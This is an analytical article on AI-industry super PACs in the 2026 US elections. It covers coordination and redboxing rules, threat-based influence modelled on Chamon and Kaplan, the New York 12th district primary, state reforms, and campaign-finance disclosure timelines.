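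That resemblance makes the networks' overlap scores harder to interpret. Suppose the super PAC in the table had spent half its advertising on AI and divided the rest as before. Its score with Marsh would have fallen from 0.85 to about 0.48, and its scores with the other three candidates would have fallen to 0.50. Leaving AI out of the ads therefore almost doubles the raw similarity with Marsh, even though the super PAC's contact with the campaign is the same in both cases. The baseline rises too, so the difference between the raw score and the baseline stays close to zero.

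The Utah and Texas slogans would probably give a similar result. Many Texas Republicans want voters to see them as MAGA warriors, and many Democrats say they have stood up to Trump, so a super PAC could think of either line without a campaign's help. The VoteVets ad for Maura Sullivan in New Hampshire is a better example of overlap worth investigating, because it repeated personal details from her redbox.

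The lack of AI content is therefore not evidence for or against coordination. To test for coordination, a researcher would have to check for redboxes and compare each video with the candidate's own ads and with ads for similar candidates the networks didn't support. Google's public archive of political ads, where Koltai found the videos, would be a good place to start, although it leaves out broadcast television and mail.

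## Influence that needs no coordination

A super PAC can change how legislators vote without contacting any of them. If it spends heavily against one legislator who wrote a strict AI bill, others can read about it and decide not to support a similar bill. The coordination ban doesn't apply to those legislators, because the group has bought no ads for them and may never need to.

### How a threat works

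Suppose the AI-funded super PAC wants Congress to override state AI laws. It spends $8 million on ads against a House member who opposes the override, and tells reporters why. Ellen Marsh, who is undecided, can find out from public sources why the group chose its target, how much it spent and how much it has left.

Marsh thinks that if she also opposes the override, there is a 10 per cent chance the group will spend $8 million against her, which is an expected $800,000 of hostile ads. If she cares only a little about the issue, she may support the override or stay quiet. If 50 members each see the same risk, the expected attacks add up to $40 million, though the group has paid for only one $8 million campaign.

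Leading the Future could not carry out all those threats. In July 2026 it had $31 million in reserve, Axios reported, enough for only three more campaigns as large as the one it ran against Alex Bores in New York. If dozens of legislators defied the group at once, most would escape such a campaign. The threat works best when each legislator expects to defy the group alone and they all believe the ads would lose them votes.

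In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan built a formal model of this kind of threat to explain why interest groups give politicians so little compared with what they seem to get back. The US sugar industry, for example, gained over $1 billion from federal support in 1998, but its PACs gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. In their model, a group's influence comes both from the money it gives a candidate and from the money it would give the candidate's opponent if the candidate refused to help.

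In the model, the typical voter chooses candidate A over candidate B when

*b* + *ε* + *W*(*τ*ᴬ) − *W*(*τ*ᴮ) + *m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ > 0

Here *b* is the voter's usual leaning towards A, and *ε* is a random shift in opinion. *τ* is each candidate's support for the group's policy, and *W* measures how voters feel about that policy, which they dislike in this model. *m* is each candidate's campaign money. Only the difference in money matters, so a dollar for B hurts A as much as a dollar for A helps.

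Suppose the group gives A, the stronger candidate, $2,000 for supporting its policy and threatens to give $10,000 to the opponent of any candidate who refuses.

| | Money for A | Money for B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the policy | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Only A refuses | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Only B refuses | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Refusing would cost A $12,000 relative to B, because A would lose its $2,000 gift and B would gain $10,000. Refusing would cost B $8,000, because A's gift would grow from $2,000 to $10,000. The group therefore spends $2,000 and gets as much support as $20,000 in ordinary gifts would buy.

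Chamon and Kaplan model contributions, which the law caps, and note that a stricter cap would weaken the threat. Independent spending has no cap, so by the same logic a super PAC with $8 million to spend, rather than the $10,000, can make a far larger threat, even though it can't give the candidate any money.

They tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. As it predicts, groups that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. The second pattern also has a simpler explanation, since a group that only wants access to legislators should give to likely winners too. Contribution records can't show which explanation is right because a successful threat leaves no payment to record. The model also includes only one interest group in each race, but a candidate who angers one AI network may get help from the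 other.

### Fairshake

Leading the Future had a recent example to follow in Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz. Sledge describes Fairshake's method as building a huge reserve, punishing candidates who want regulation the industry doesn't want, and giving money to allies in both parties. The crypto industry spent at least $133 million on federal races in 2024, according to The Intercept (2024).

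About $40 million of this went into the Ohio Senate race, where the industry wanted to remove Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". That claim is doubtful, because Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than four, so he might well have lost even without the crypto money. But for the threat to work, other senators only had to believe that Fairshake had beaten him.

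They had less reason to believe it after November 2026. Brown won a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat despite $64 million in crypto spending against him and for his opponent. Fairshake still claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent across all its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to the losing side.

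Fairshake also spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, which she won by almost eight points. Fortune (2026) reported that the crypto and AI money had become a "lightning rod" in the state's primaries. White argues that lawmakers now have much less to fear. They probably do, but even a senator who could survive $64 million in attacks would want to avoid them.

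### The New York primary

The AI networks' biggest fight was over an open House seat in Manhattan, New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. Its ads attacked him over work that his former employer, the data company Palantir, did for immigration authorities. A voter could have watched them without learning that the group opposed him over AI regulation.

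*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes the writer Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, saying before the vote that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. She thought a major aim of the super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates". Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, agreed. He thought Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect attacks if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support.

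Press accounts put the total AI spending on the race anywhere from $21 million to $27 million.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed's tracker, two main networks | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | $21.4 million |
| Sledge, two main networks | – | – | $21.3 million |
| Stan, two main networks | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million |
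| *Fortune*, all AI super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

The sources agree that the networks spent about $8 million against Bores, but they differ, mainly on how much spending in his support to count. The *Fortune* figures, from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), include spending by every super PAC that backed Bores for his position on AI safety. Roughly $6 million of the support therefore seems to have come from groups outside Public First's network.

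Federal filings support the higher total. White (2026) used them in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* to calculate that crypto and AI groups had spent $105.6 million on three races. Subtracting about $64 million for Ohio and $14 million for Nebraska's Senate race leaves a little over $27 million for the New York primary. The *Fortune* headline is less accurate about who paid, since super PACs, not the two companies, bought the ads.

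Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily for Lasher, but the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. Observers had expected Lasher to win, so it is hard to tell from the result whether the attacks on Bores worked.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future didn't get a friendlier representative. On election night he told the "two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

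A legislator considering an AI bill could draw opposite lessons from this. Bores lost after facing $8 million in attacks, which is discouraging. But he also got more than twice as much support from the other side, and the voters chose someone with similar views. In Chamon and Kaplan's terms, Public First had more than cancelled the financial penalty. That protection is only useful to legislators who expect to get it, and a group that spends $13 million on one candidate can't do the same for many others.

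### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan.

The network spent more supporting Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina than on any other competitive race. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including spending during her primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

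Public First's results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican House member from Colorado, who lost his seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through a House primary, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent.

Most Republicans in close races who had support from either network lost. But Republicans lost close races across the country, including many in which the AI groups spent little or nothing, so these losses don show that AI money hurt the candidates or made no difference. Similarly, the crypto industry spent heavily against Brown in both of his Ohio elections, and the result changed with the national mood.

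The results are evidence against the idea that AI groups could decide who won competitive seats. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results are less useful for judging influence over policy. The groups had little chance of changing the result in a safe seat, but the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped.

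### Looking for influence in votes

Votes and bills are better evidence of a threat's effect than election results, since a threat works by changing what officeholders do. The crypto industry has a longer record than the AI industry, and its first big success came soon after the 2024 elections, when Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. The act set rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it.

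Two of the eighteen, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, had each benefited from about $10 million in spending by crypto groups in 2024. That support might explain their votes, but most of the other sixteen had received nothing comparable. They may have feared that crypto groups would spend against them, as they had against Sherrod Brown, or they may have thought the bill was a good one. We can't tell which from the vote alone.

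Fairshake's reputation also had limits before its losses in November 2026. The industry's next priority was the Clarity Act, a broader bill on digital assets, which the Senate blocked in September (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). At that point the network still had its 2024 record and a great deal of money.

Research on ordinary campaign contributions is also inconclusive. Chamon and Kaplan report that many studies find no statistically significant link between contributions and votes in Congress. Under their theory, a legislator who gives in to a threat may receive no money and would therefore look uninfluenced in the data. This could explain the findings, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes other ways companies can influence votes, such as charitable giving, political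 connections and mobilising employees.

The threat of super PAC spending may have helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August and named Bores as its target in November. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, but only after negotiating changes that cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The timing is consistent with the threat having worked, but technology companies had also lobbied Hochul directly, and the changes brought the Act closer to a milder law that California had passed in September. Either the lobbying or the California law could explain the outcome without the super PAC.

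In Congress, the obvious baseline is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If many senators later support overriding state AI laws, a researcher could compare those who face re-election soon with those who are retiring. Both groups hear the same arguments and meet the same lobbyists, but attack ads can't make a retiring senator lose an election. A larger shift among senators seeking re-election would be fairly good evidence that threats had worked, though it could also reflect pressure from voters.

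A threat works more easily when voters care little about the issue. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. A legislator can give way on such an issue without losing many votes. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a candidate loses less by supporting a policy that voters hardly notice. But the industry's spending may be eroding this advantage, because it made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

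### Bribes through independent groups

Threats like these are not corruption in the Supreme Court's narrow sense. *Citizens United* also held that independent spending doesn't lead to corruption in that sense, or to the appearance of it.

The best-known recent case of bribes passing through a supposedly independent group comes from Ohio. Starting in 2017, the electricity company FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) group secretly controlled by Larry Householder, a Republican state legislator. Householder used the money to help elect allies, who then made him speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 he pushed through a law that provided a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. The group also paid for a campaign to stop voters from overturning the law, and some of the money covered Householder's personal expenses.

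FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid for official action, and agreed to a $230 million penalty. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The case shows a weakness in relying on the label "independent", though it doesn't refute *Citizens United* outright. Householder ran Generation Now, so its spending for him wasn't really independent, and a defender of the ruling could say that bribery law worked. But much of the benefit to him came from ads for other candidates, whose victories made him speaker. A check for contact between each ad's buyer and the candidate it named could miss the politician who gained most. Generation Now also didn't have to name its donors, and prosecutors proved the scheme with recordings, bank records and cooperating witnesses, which the public didn't have when the legislature voted.

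The Court's claim about the appearance of corruption is easier to test. Robertson, Winkelman and colleagues (2016), in *The Appearance and the Reality of Quid Pro Quo Corruption*, recruited 45 people to serve as mock grand jurors and decide whether a case should go to trial. An experienced prosecutor presented the case against a congressman and a chief executive, and actors played the witnesses. The executive's company had given $50,000 to a 501(c)(4) group that ran ads favourable to the congressman, who then became willing to support a legal change the company wanted. The two men had never met and dealt only through a lobbyist. An aide testified that the congressman's office didn't coordinate with outside groups.

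After deliberating, 33 of the 45 jurors voted to indict, and two of the three juries reached the 12 votes they needed. The researchers had designed the facts to resemble everyday politics in Washington.

They then gave 1,271 people online a written version of the trial and varied the details at random. When the congressman and the executive knew each other's interests and acted accordingly, with no contact, 43 per cent voted to convict at least one of them. When a lobbyist connected the two, 77 per cent did, close to the 84 per cent who convicted after an explicit deal. A $250,000 payment to an independent group led to about the same rate of convictions as a $5,000 gift to the candidate.

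The last comparison is weaker evidence against the Court than it seems, because the amounts differed. Jurors may have considered independent money less corrupt per dollar, with the larger sum making up the difference. The 43 per cent figure could mean that legal spending looks corrupt to many ordinary people, or that people who distrust politicians will convict them on little evidence. Instructions on the legal definition of bribery made no clear difference to the verdicts, and people were more willing to convict a politician from the other party. Both findings support the second reading.

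Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the Court's categorical statement that independent spending creates no appearance of corruption, because jurors who convict on thin evidence still think they have seen corruption. The Court offered no comparable evidence for its view of what the public would think.

### Donors who already agree

The main alternative explanation for the AI networks' spending is that they back people who already agree with them. Bores had written the RAISE Act before Public First spent anything on him, so the group didn't need to buy his opinion. According to White's election guide, crypto groups' biggest general election support for Democrats, about $1 million each, went to three House incumbents who had already voted for both the GENIUS and Clarity Acts. Spending that follows a vote may be a reward, or it may be the usual support a group gives its allies.

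Unions, gun-control groups and anti-abortion groups spend money in the same way, and few people call the spending corrupt when they agree with the cause. The two AI networks disagree less than their ads might suggest. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, both accept some guardrails on AI and overlap on issues such as protecting children online. Someone can sincerely hold either network's position, and helping to elect people who share it is ordinary politics.

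This argument is convincing for money spent on allies, but threats are aimed at people who disagree. Unions also make threats, and may promise to campaign against anyone who votes for a trade deal. But the force of a union's threat depends partly on how many voters belong to it, whereas the force of Leading the Future's depended largely on the wealth of four people. Under *Buckley*, Congress can't use that difference to justify limiting spending.

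A legislator's record can help distinguish agreement from pressure. If Ellen Marsh had supported a national AI law for years before the super PAC spent $400,000 on an ad praising her for it, the ad would be poor evidence of influence. If she had written a strict AI bill and dropped it a week after the group attacked a colleague over a similar one, the timing would suggest influence, even if nobody from the group had called her office.

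## Stricter rules in states and in proposed federal law

States and cities set the coordination rules for their own elections, and some are stricter than the FEC's. These rules don't apply to races for Congress, so they could not have affected the AI networks' ads about Alex Bores or Chris Gober. But California's rules cover the state races in which Meta's dormant California committee could spend its $20 million. Maine's cover the state's race for governor, and Philadelphia's cover only city offices.

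| Change | Weakness it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count redboxes as requests | Campaigns can instruct super PACs in public | Philadelphia; a bill in the US House |
| Presume coordination when the two sides share consultants or recent staff | The proof is usually in private emails | California |
| Lengthen the 120-day cooling-off period | A campaign's plans can stay useful for longer | A 2021 House bill |
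| Restrict super PACs that a candidate or close associates run | A candidate can build a super PAC before declaring | Philadelphia; California |
| Stop candidates raising money for supportive groups | Candidates can appear at super PAC fundraisers | Philadelphia |

### Philadelphia's redboxing rule

Philadelphia adopted a rule on redboxing in 2022. Under the Philadelphia Board of Ethics' *Regulation 1*, a public message counts as an instruction to a spender if it suggests both that some or all voters should learn particular information and how to present that information, for example with the words "voters need to hear". An ad based on such an instruction counts as a contribution to the candidate and is subject to a contribution limit.

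In one of the regulation's examples, a candidate posts a red box on his website saying that voters in South Philadelphia need to hear about his support for dog parks. A PAC that has had no other contact with the campaign spends $25,000 on a truck that drives around South Philadelphia playing a recording about dog parks. The PAC has made an illegal contribution and the campaign has received one.

The PAC has a defence if it can show an independent basis for the ad. In another example, a PAC buys newspaper ads about a candidate's promise to rid the city of spotted lanternflies, and the campaign then posts that voters "need to read" about it. The ads don't count as coordinated because the PAC produces an older article quoting the candidate on lanternflies and invoices showing it paid for the ads before the post appeared.

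Under a rule like this, the web post asking for ads about Ellen Marsh in the first half of October would probably turn the super PAC's $400,000 ad into a contribution. The super PAC would have to explain its choices, which makes sense because it has the evidence. But a rich group that polls every district could often cite its own poll to justify choosing the same subject as the post. It would have a harder time explaining identical wording, or airtime it bought two days after the post.

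### The complaints in Maine

Maine has no special rule on redboxes, but its law, like the federal statute, treats spending at a candidate's "request or suggestion" as a contribution. In April 2026 James Kilbreth, a former assistant attorney general, asked the state's ethics commission to investigate a redbox on the website of Nirav Shah, a Democratic candidate for governor. Shah's lawyer, Newell Augur, asked the commission to also look at two of Shah's rivals, Troy Jackson and Hannah Pingree.

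The commission's executive director discussed the messages in a memo, *Complaints against Democratic Gubernatorial Candidates on Redboxing* (Wayne, 2026). Jackson's message called for a "paid communications campaign", and Pingree's had asked for one to start "as soon as possible with a digital and mail plan". Wayne invited the campaigns to offer an innocent explanation but wrote that his staff were struggling to think of one.

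He still recommended guidance instead of an investigation. In his view, posting a redbox breaks the law only if it leads an outside group to spend more than the $2,075 contribution limit. Kilbreth had not identified any outside spending for Shah, and Wayne thought Augur had not sufficiently connected Jackson's redbox to a PAC's recent spending. Pingree's campaign had apparently removed its redbox before anyone complained.

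Wayne's draft guidance warned candidates that, for the rest of the 2026 campaign, the commission might treat redboxes as suggestions, depending on the circumstances. Augur objected that the commission would end up regulating the political content of campaign websites. After the commissioners discussed the issue on 27 May, McCauley (2026), in *Maine Ethics suggests going further than federal rules in policing candidate communications*, reported that the commission was taking a stricter approach than the federal government. The complaints seem to have led to a warning for future cases but no penalties.

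Maine's approach is easier to defend as a limit on money rather than speech, because a candidate who posts a redbox that nobody follows has done nothing illegal. But it is harder to enforce than Philadelphia's, because someone has to prove that the redbox caused the spending.

### The federal bill

Jill Tokuda, a Democratic House member from Hawaii, has sponsored the Stop Illegal Campaign Coordination Act, which would reverse the FEC's position on public requests. The FEC would have to presume coordination when an outside group's spending is "materially consistent" with a campaign's or party's instructions or suggestions. Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know About New Legislation to Prevent “Redboxing” in Campaigns*, which endorses the bill, lists the factors the FEC would consider:

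- whether the campaign suggests that voters should learn specific information
- whether it names an audience
- whether it recommends a medium
- whether it provides wording or footage that the group reuses
- whether it uses a signal to set the instructions apart

According to the group, a single factor would trigger the presumption. It could then apply too broadly, because nearly every campaign uses its website to tell voters what it thinks they should know. If Marsh described her support for a national AI law on her site, a super PAC that praised her for it might have to prove its independence. Requiring a detail that only an advertiser could use, such as a target audience or a medium, would avoid most of this problem.

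The presumption would make coordination easier to prove, but four commissioners would still have to vote to act on it. A clear statute would at least make a dismissal harder to defend in court, unless commissioners cited prosecutorial discretion.

### Groups that a candidate helps to build

Philadelphia's rule on fundraising was tested in 2023, when the supermarket owner Jeff Brown ran for mayor. About five weeks before the Democratic primary, the Philadelphia Board of Ethics asked a court to stop the super PAC For a Better Philadelphia and a related nonprofit from spending on the election. In *Board of Ethics files emergency petition to enforce city campaign finance law* (2023), the board alleged that the two groups had coordinated with Brown to get around the city's contribution limit, then $25,200 a year.

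The local news site Billy Penn (2023) reported that emails showed Brown had helped organise a fundraising dinner for the super PAC in August 2022. His company had given the super PAC $1.25 million. Billy Penn also reported that the super PAC agreed to freeze its election spending through the November general election. But in September, a judge dismissed the board's case because Brown had not yet declared his candidacy when he helped raise the money.

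The board appealed but soon dropped the appeal because a decision could take years, according to Audacy's *Philadelphia Ethics Board drops appeal against PAC that backed Jeff Brown mayoral*. Brown and the super PAC sued the board in turn. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A judge dismissed a lawsuit that ex-mayoral candidate Jeff Brown filed against* (2024) reported that they had lost in the first court and were appealing.

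The freeze is the clearest evidence that a stricter local rule changed a super PAC's behaviour, but the board lost the case that led to it. Brown finished fifth, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) attributed his defeat partly to the dispute. An agency that enforces an uncertain rule weeks before a vote can harm a candidate whom a court later clears.

The board then rewrote its regulation, with effect from May 2024, to cover what people do before they become candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *Philadelphia Moves to End Illegal Coordination Between Campaigns and Wealthy Special Interests* recommends the changes as a model for other governments. The current text goes well beyond the federal test in three ways:

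- If a candidate raises money for a group in the 12 months before an election, everything the group spends after receiving or being promised that money counts as coordinated.
- If a candidate set up or controlled a group in the two years before an election, the group's spending counts as coordinated.
- If one donor provides at least half of a group's money in the 12 months before an election, that donor's dealings with a candidate count as the group's own.

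The two-year provision would probably have covered New Republican, the super PAC that Rick Scott chaired before his 2018 Senate campaign. The provision on large donors matters more for the AI networks, which work in many races. Leading the Future provided most of Think Big's money, and Public First Action provided most of Jobs and Democracy's. If federal law had a similar provision, a candidate who planned an ad with the leaders of either central group would count as coordinating with the super PAC that bought it. But the wording covers only a group's direct funder, so it might not apply to Andreessen or Anthropic, who gave to the central groups.

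### Shared consultants and former staff

California presumes coordination in several situations, such as when a group hires a consultant who is advising the candidate on strategy in the same election, or when the candidate's former senior staff run the group. The group can rebut the presumption with evidence that it acted independently. In the Marsh example, California's rule would give the super PAC a reason to ask what the media buyer knew before deciding whether to hire it. Under the federal rule, an investigator has to prove that the media buyer used or passed on private information.

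In *All Hope is Not Lost*, a master's thesis for the reform group California Common Cause, Albright argues that the state lets groups rebut the presumption too easily, even when the coordination is obvious. He also criticises California for leaving out issue ads and recommends making some presumptions impossible to rebut.

That last recommendation would be hard to defend in court. In a 1996 case about a party committee in Colorado, the Supreme Court refused to treat spending as coordinated without evidence that it was. Absolute presumptions would also punish groups that share a firm only because the market is small. Unlike California, Philadelphia doesn't treat a shared vendor as coordination by itself.

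Longer cooling-off periods raise similar problems. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2021 but the Senate did not, would have replaced the 120-day limit with two years for shared consultants and four years for former advisers who run an outside group. Two years would cover a whole House campaign, so a manager could no longer leave in May and use the campaign's plans in September. The longer limit would also restrict people who know nothing of value, unless the law exempted those who could show that.

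California's experience doesn't suggest that stricter coordination rules reduce outside spending. Albright reports that outside groups spent $78 million on the state's 2022 legislative races, about 25 per cent more than in 2020 and nearly twice as much as in 2018. Nearly a third of the races had no incumbent, which attracted money. The rules also aim to keep spending independent rather than to reduce it, so the totals don't measure whether they succeed.

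### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Coordination rules don't limit how much donors can give a super PAC. In November 2024, nearly 75 per cent of Maine's voters approved such a limit, capping contributions to super PACs in state elections at $5,000 a year. Two conservative PACs sued, and in July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine struck down the cap, relying on *SpeechNow*, the 2010 decision that made super PACs possible. The state appealed.

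A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026. Maine's side argues that even if an independent ad can't corrupt a candidate, the gift that pays for it can. For example, a candidate could promise an AI investor a vote in return for $5 million to a friendly super PAC, even if the super PAC knew nothing about the promise and planned its ads independently. CommonWealth Beacon's *Appeals court judges seem open to Maine limits on super PAC contributions* quotes one of the judges, Seth Aframe, as saying that a senator who wants such a group to have plenty of money "might do something to get it well funded".

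This is a serious objection to *SpeechNow*, which reasoned that because a group's ads can't corrupt, gifts to the group can't either. Charles Miller, a lawyer for the PACs, replied that a state may regulate only money that ends up under a candidate's control, and that anything else is "simply influence and access". Bribery law already forbids the trade in the example. But *Buckley* allowed caps on gifts to candidates because bribery law catches only the most blatant deals. The same reasoning could support a cap on gifts to super PACs.

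The Supreme Court's ruling on party spending in *NRSC v. FEC* made Maine's measure harder to defend. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in passing that outside groups "have a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money". Miller told the appeals court that this meant "Game over". Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor whose group Equal Citizens helped write the measure, answered that Miller was still confusing limits on contributions with limits on spending. Lessig is right that the case was not about contributions to super PACs, so the remark doesn't settle whether states can limit them, but it suggests that a majority of the justices would reject such limits.

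The district court's decision remains the latest ruling. Davis (2026), in *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*, expected the appeals court to take months to rule, and explained that a decision for Maine would conflict with *SpeechNow* and send the case towards the Supreme Court. Every other federal appeals court to consider such a cap has rejected it.

A national cap of $5,000 would affect the AI networks far more than any coordination rule. To raise $75 million in a year, Leading the Future would need 15,000 people giving the maximum, instead of the four who provided nearly all its money. Those four and their companies could still buy unlimited ads themselves.

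A Hawaii law denies corporations and other "artificial persons" the power to spend on elections. Opponents have challenged it in court. Montana scheduled a vote on a similar measure for November 2026. Such a law could stop Meta from paying for ads in a state race, but Andreessen or Brockman could still buy them in his own name.

### What perfect enforcement would leave

If the FEC could read every message between campaigns and super PACs and punished every violation, campaigns would lose some useful help, and super PACs would have to guess more often. But Leading the Future could still have run its ads against Bores, and other legislators could still have drawn a lesson from them. Public First could still have outspent Leading the Future to support Bores. Winners would still know which network had helped them, and donors could still pay for coordinated ads through a political party.

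A company may need little from a candidate it supports, as in a case Albright describes from California's 2022 elections. Four oil companies provided all the money for a group that spent more than $550,000 on digital ads supporting Angelique Ashby, a Democratic candidate for the state senate. Her opponent, Dave Jones, supported a plan to cap the industry's windfall profits. Ashby publicly denounced the companies' support and narrowly won.

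## What filings reveal and what an AI company should disclose

Voters in Ashby's race could find out that oil companies were paying for ads supporting her, because California makes outside groups list their largest donors in their ads. An ad in a race for Congress only has to name the group that bought it. Voters have to search other records to learn who funded the group, and some of those records come out after the election.

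### The reporting timetable

| Record | What it shows | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer in the ad | The group that paid, and that no candidate authorised the ad | With the ad |
| 24-hour and 48-hour reports | The cost, the vendor, and the candidate the ad supports or opposes | A day or two after the ad runs |
| A super PAC's regular reports | Donors of more than $200, and payments to vendors | Monthly or quarterly in an election year |
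| Online ad archives | The ad, its buyer, its dates and a rough cost | Usually within days |
| A nonprofit's tax return | Income, grants, largest contractors and political spending, but not donors' names | May to November of the following year |

Spending on election ads becomes public quickly. Under the Federal Election Commission's *Independent expenditures*, a super PAC has 48 hours to report its ads once it has spent $10,000 on a race. In the last 20 days before the vote, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the threshold falls to $1,000. The deadline is counted from when an ad runs, so a super PAC can book a month of airtime and report nothing until the first ad is on television. A 501(c)(4) group that buys election ads itself must file the same rapid reports, and a quarterly report once it has spent more than $250 on an election, according to the FEC.

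Donors' names are disclosed much more slowly. A super PAC that reports quarterly may also have to file 12 days before an election, but that report covers only gifts received by the 20th day before the vote. For the New York primary on 23 June 2026, the cut-off was 3 June. If an AI investor had given a super PAC $5 million on 4 June, the public would have learned of it on 15 July from a quarterly report, or on 20 July from a monthly one.

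Candidates' own campaigns must report late gifts faster, disclosing any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours in the final weeks before an election. A donor who gave Alex Bores $1,000 on 10 June would have appeared in public records by 12 June, while the investor's $5 million would have stayed private for almost six weeks.

Something similar happened in that race. Dario Amodei gave Public First PAC $1 million in May, and the group helped fund ads for Bores that quarter. Because it funded them through a sister super PAC, it apparently did not have to file a pre-election report. Its quarterly report was due on 15 July, and the Politico story Koltai links to about the gift is dated 16 July, more than three weeks after the primary.

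Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future on 12 September 2025, according to Citation Needed, but the group's report for the second half of that year was not due until 31 January 2026. In between, the group named Bores as its first target. The delay mattered less because the press had already reported Brockman's support when the group launched. In South Carolina, Building the Future began running ads in mid-October, and its next regular report was not due until 3 December, a month after the election.

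Tax returns are the slowest filings to appear. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year has until 15 May to file and can extend the deadline to 15 November, so the 2026 returns for Build American AI and Public First Action may not appear until a year after the midterms. The public copies won't name donors, and since 2020 groups of this kind haven't had to name them to the Internal Revenue Service either.

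### Where the trail ends

Google's archive, where Koltai found the ad calling Ben McAdams an opponent of MAGA, lists Think Big as the buyer. Think Big's FEC reports list Leading the Future as its main donor, and Leading the Future's reports list Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans as donors. Anyone can use these records to trace the ad to the people who paid for it in about an hour.

The same search fails for the Texas ad supporting Colin Allred. Jobs and Democracy bought the ad, and its largest donor was Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with no public list of donors. Anthropic's gifts are known because Anthropic announced them, but the terms of those gifts rule out election ads. The donors whose money paid for the ad are mostly unknown.

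Citation Needed argues that Leading the Future's layers of committees obscure where its money came from. The layers do make the money slower to trace, but it can still be traced from one super PAC to the next because each has to name the group that funded it. It can't be traced this way past a nonprofit such as Public First Action or Build American AI, which generally doesn't have to disclose its donors.

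Suppose an AI investor wants to help Ellen Marsh without attracting attention. The investor gives $5 million to a nonprofit that supports a national AI law, and the nonprofit later gives $4 million to a super PAC that buys ads for Marsh. Federal law forbids giving money in someone else's name, so the investor can't direct the nonprofit to pass the money along as its own. But if the investor gives no instructions and the nonprofit makes its own choice, the super PAC reports $4 million from the nonprofit and nobody has to name the investor. Marsh may still find out, since the investor is free to tell her.

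### What the companies publish

OpenAI has made the broadest public statement about its own giving. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded PAC. OpenAI promises to be transparent if that changes. The statement acknowledges that the Brockmans have supported Leading the Future but doesn't give the amount.

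The post doesn't mention that an OpenAI executive helped the group get started. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the group's founders had consulted Lehane and that he is not currently involved. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Josh Vlasto to co-lead the group, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

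Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in text messages that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his work and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future responded that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Zac Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either.

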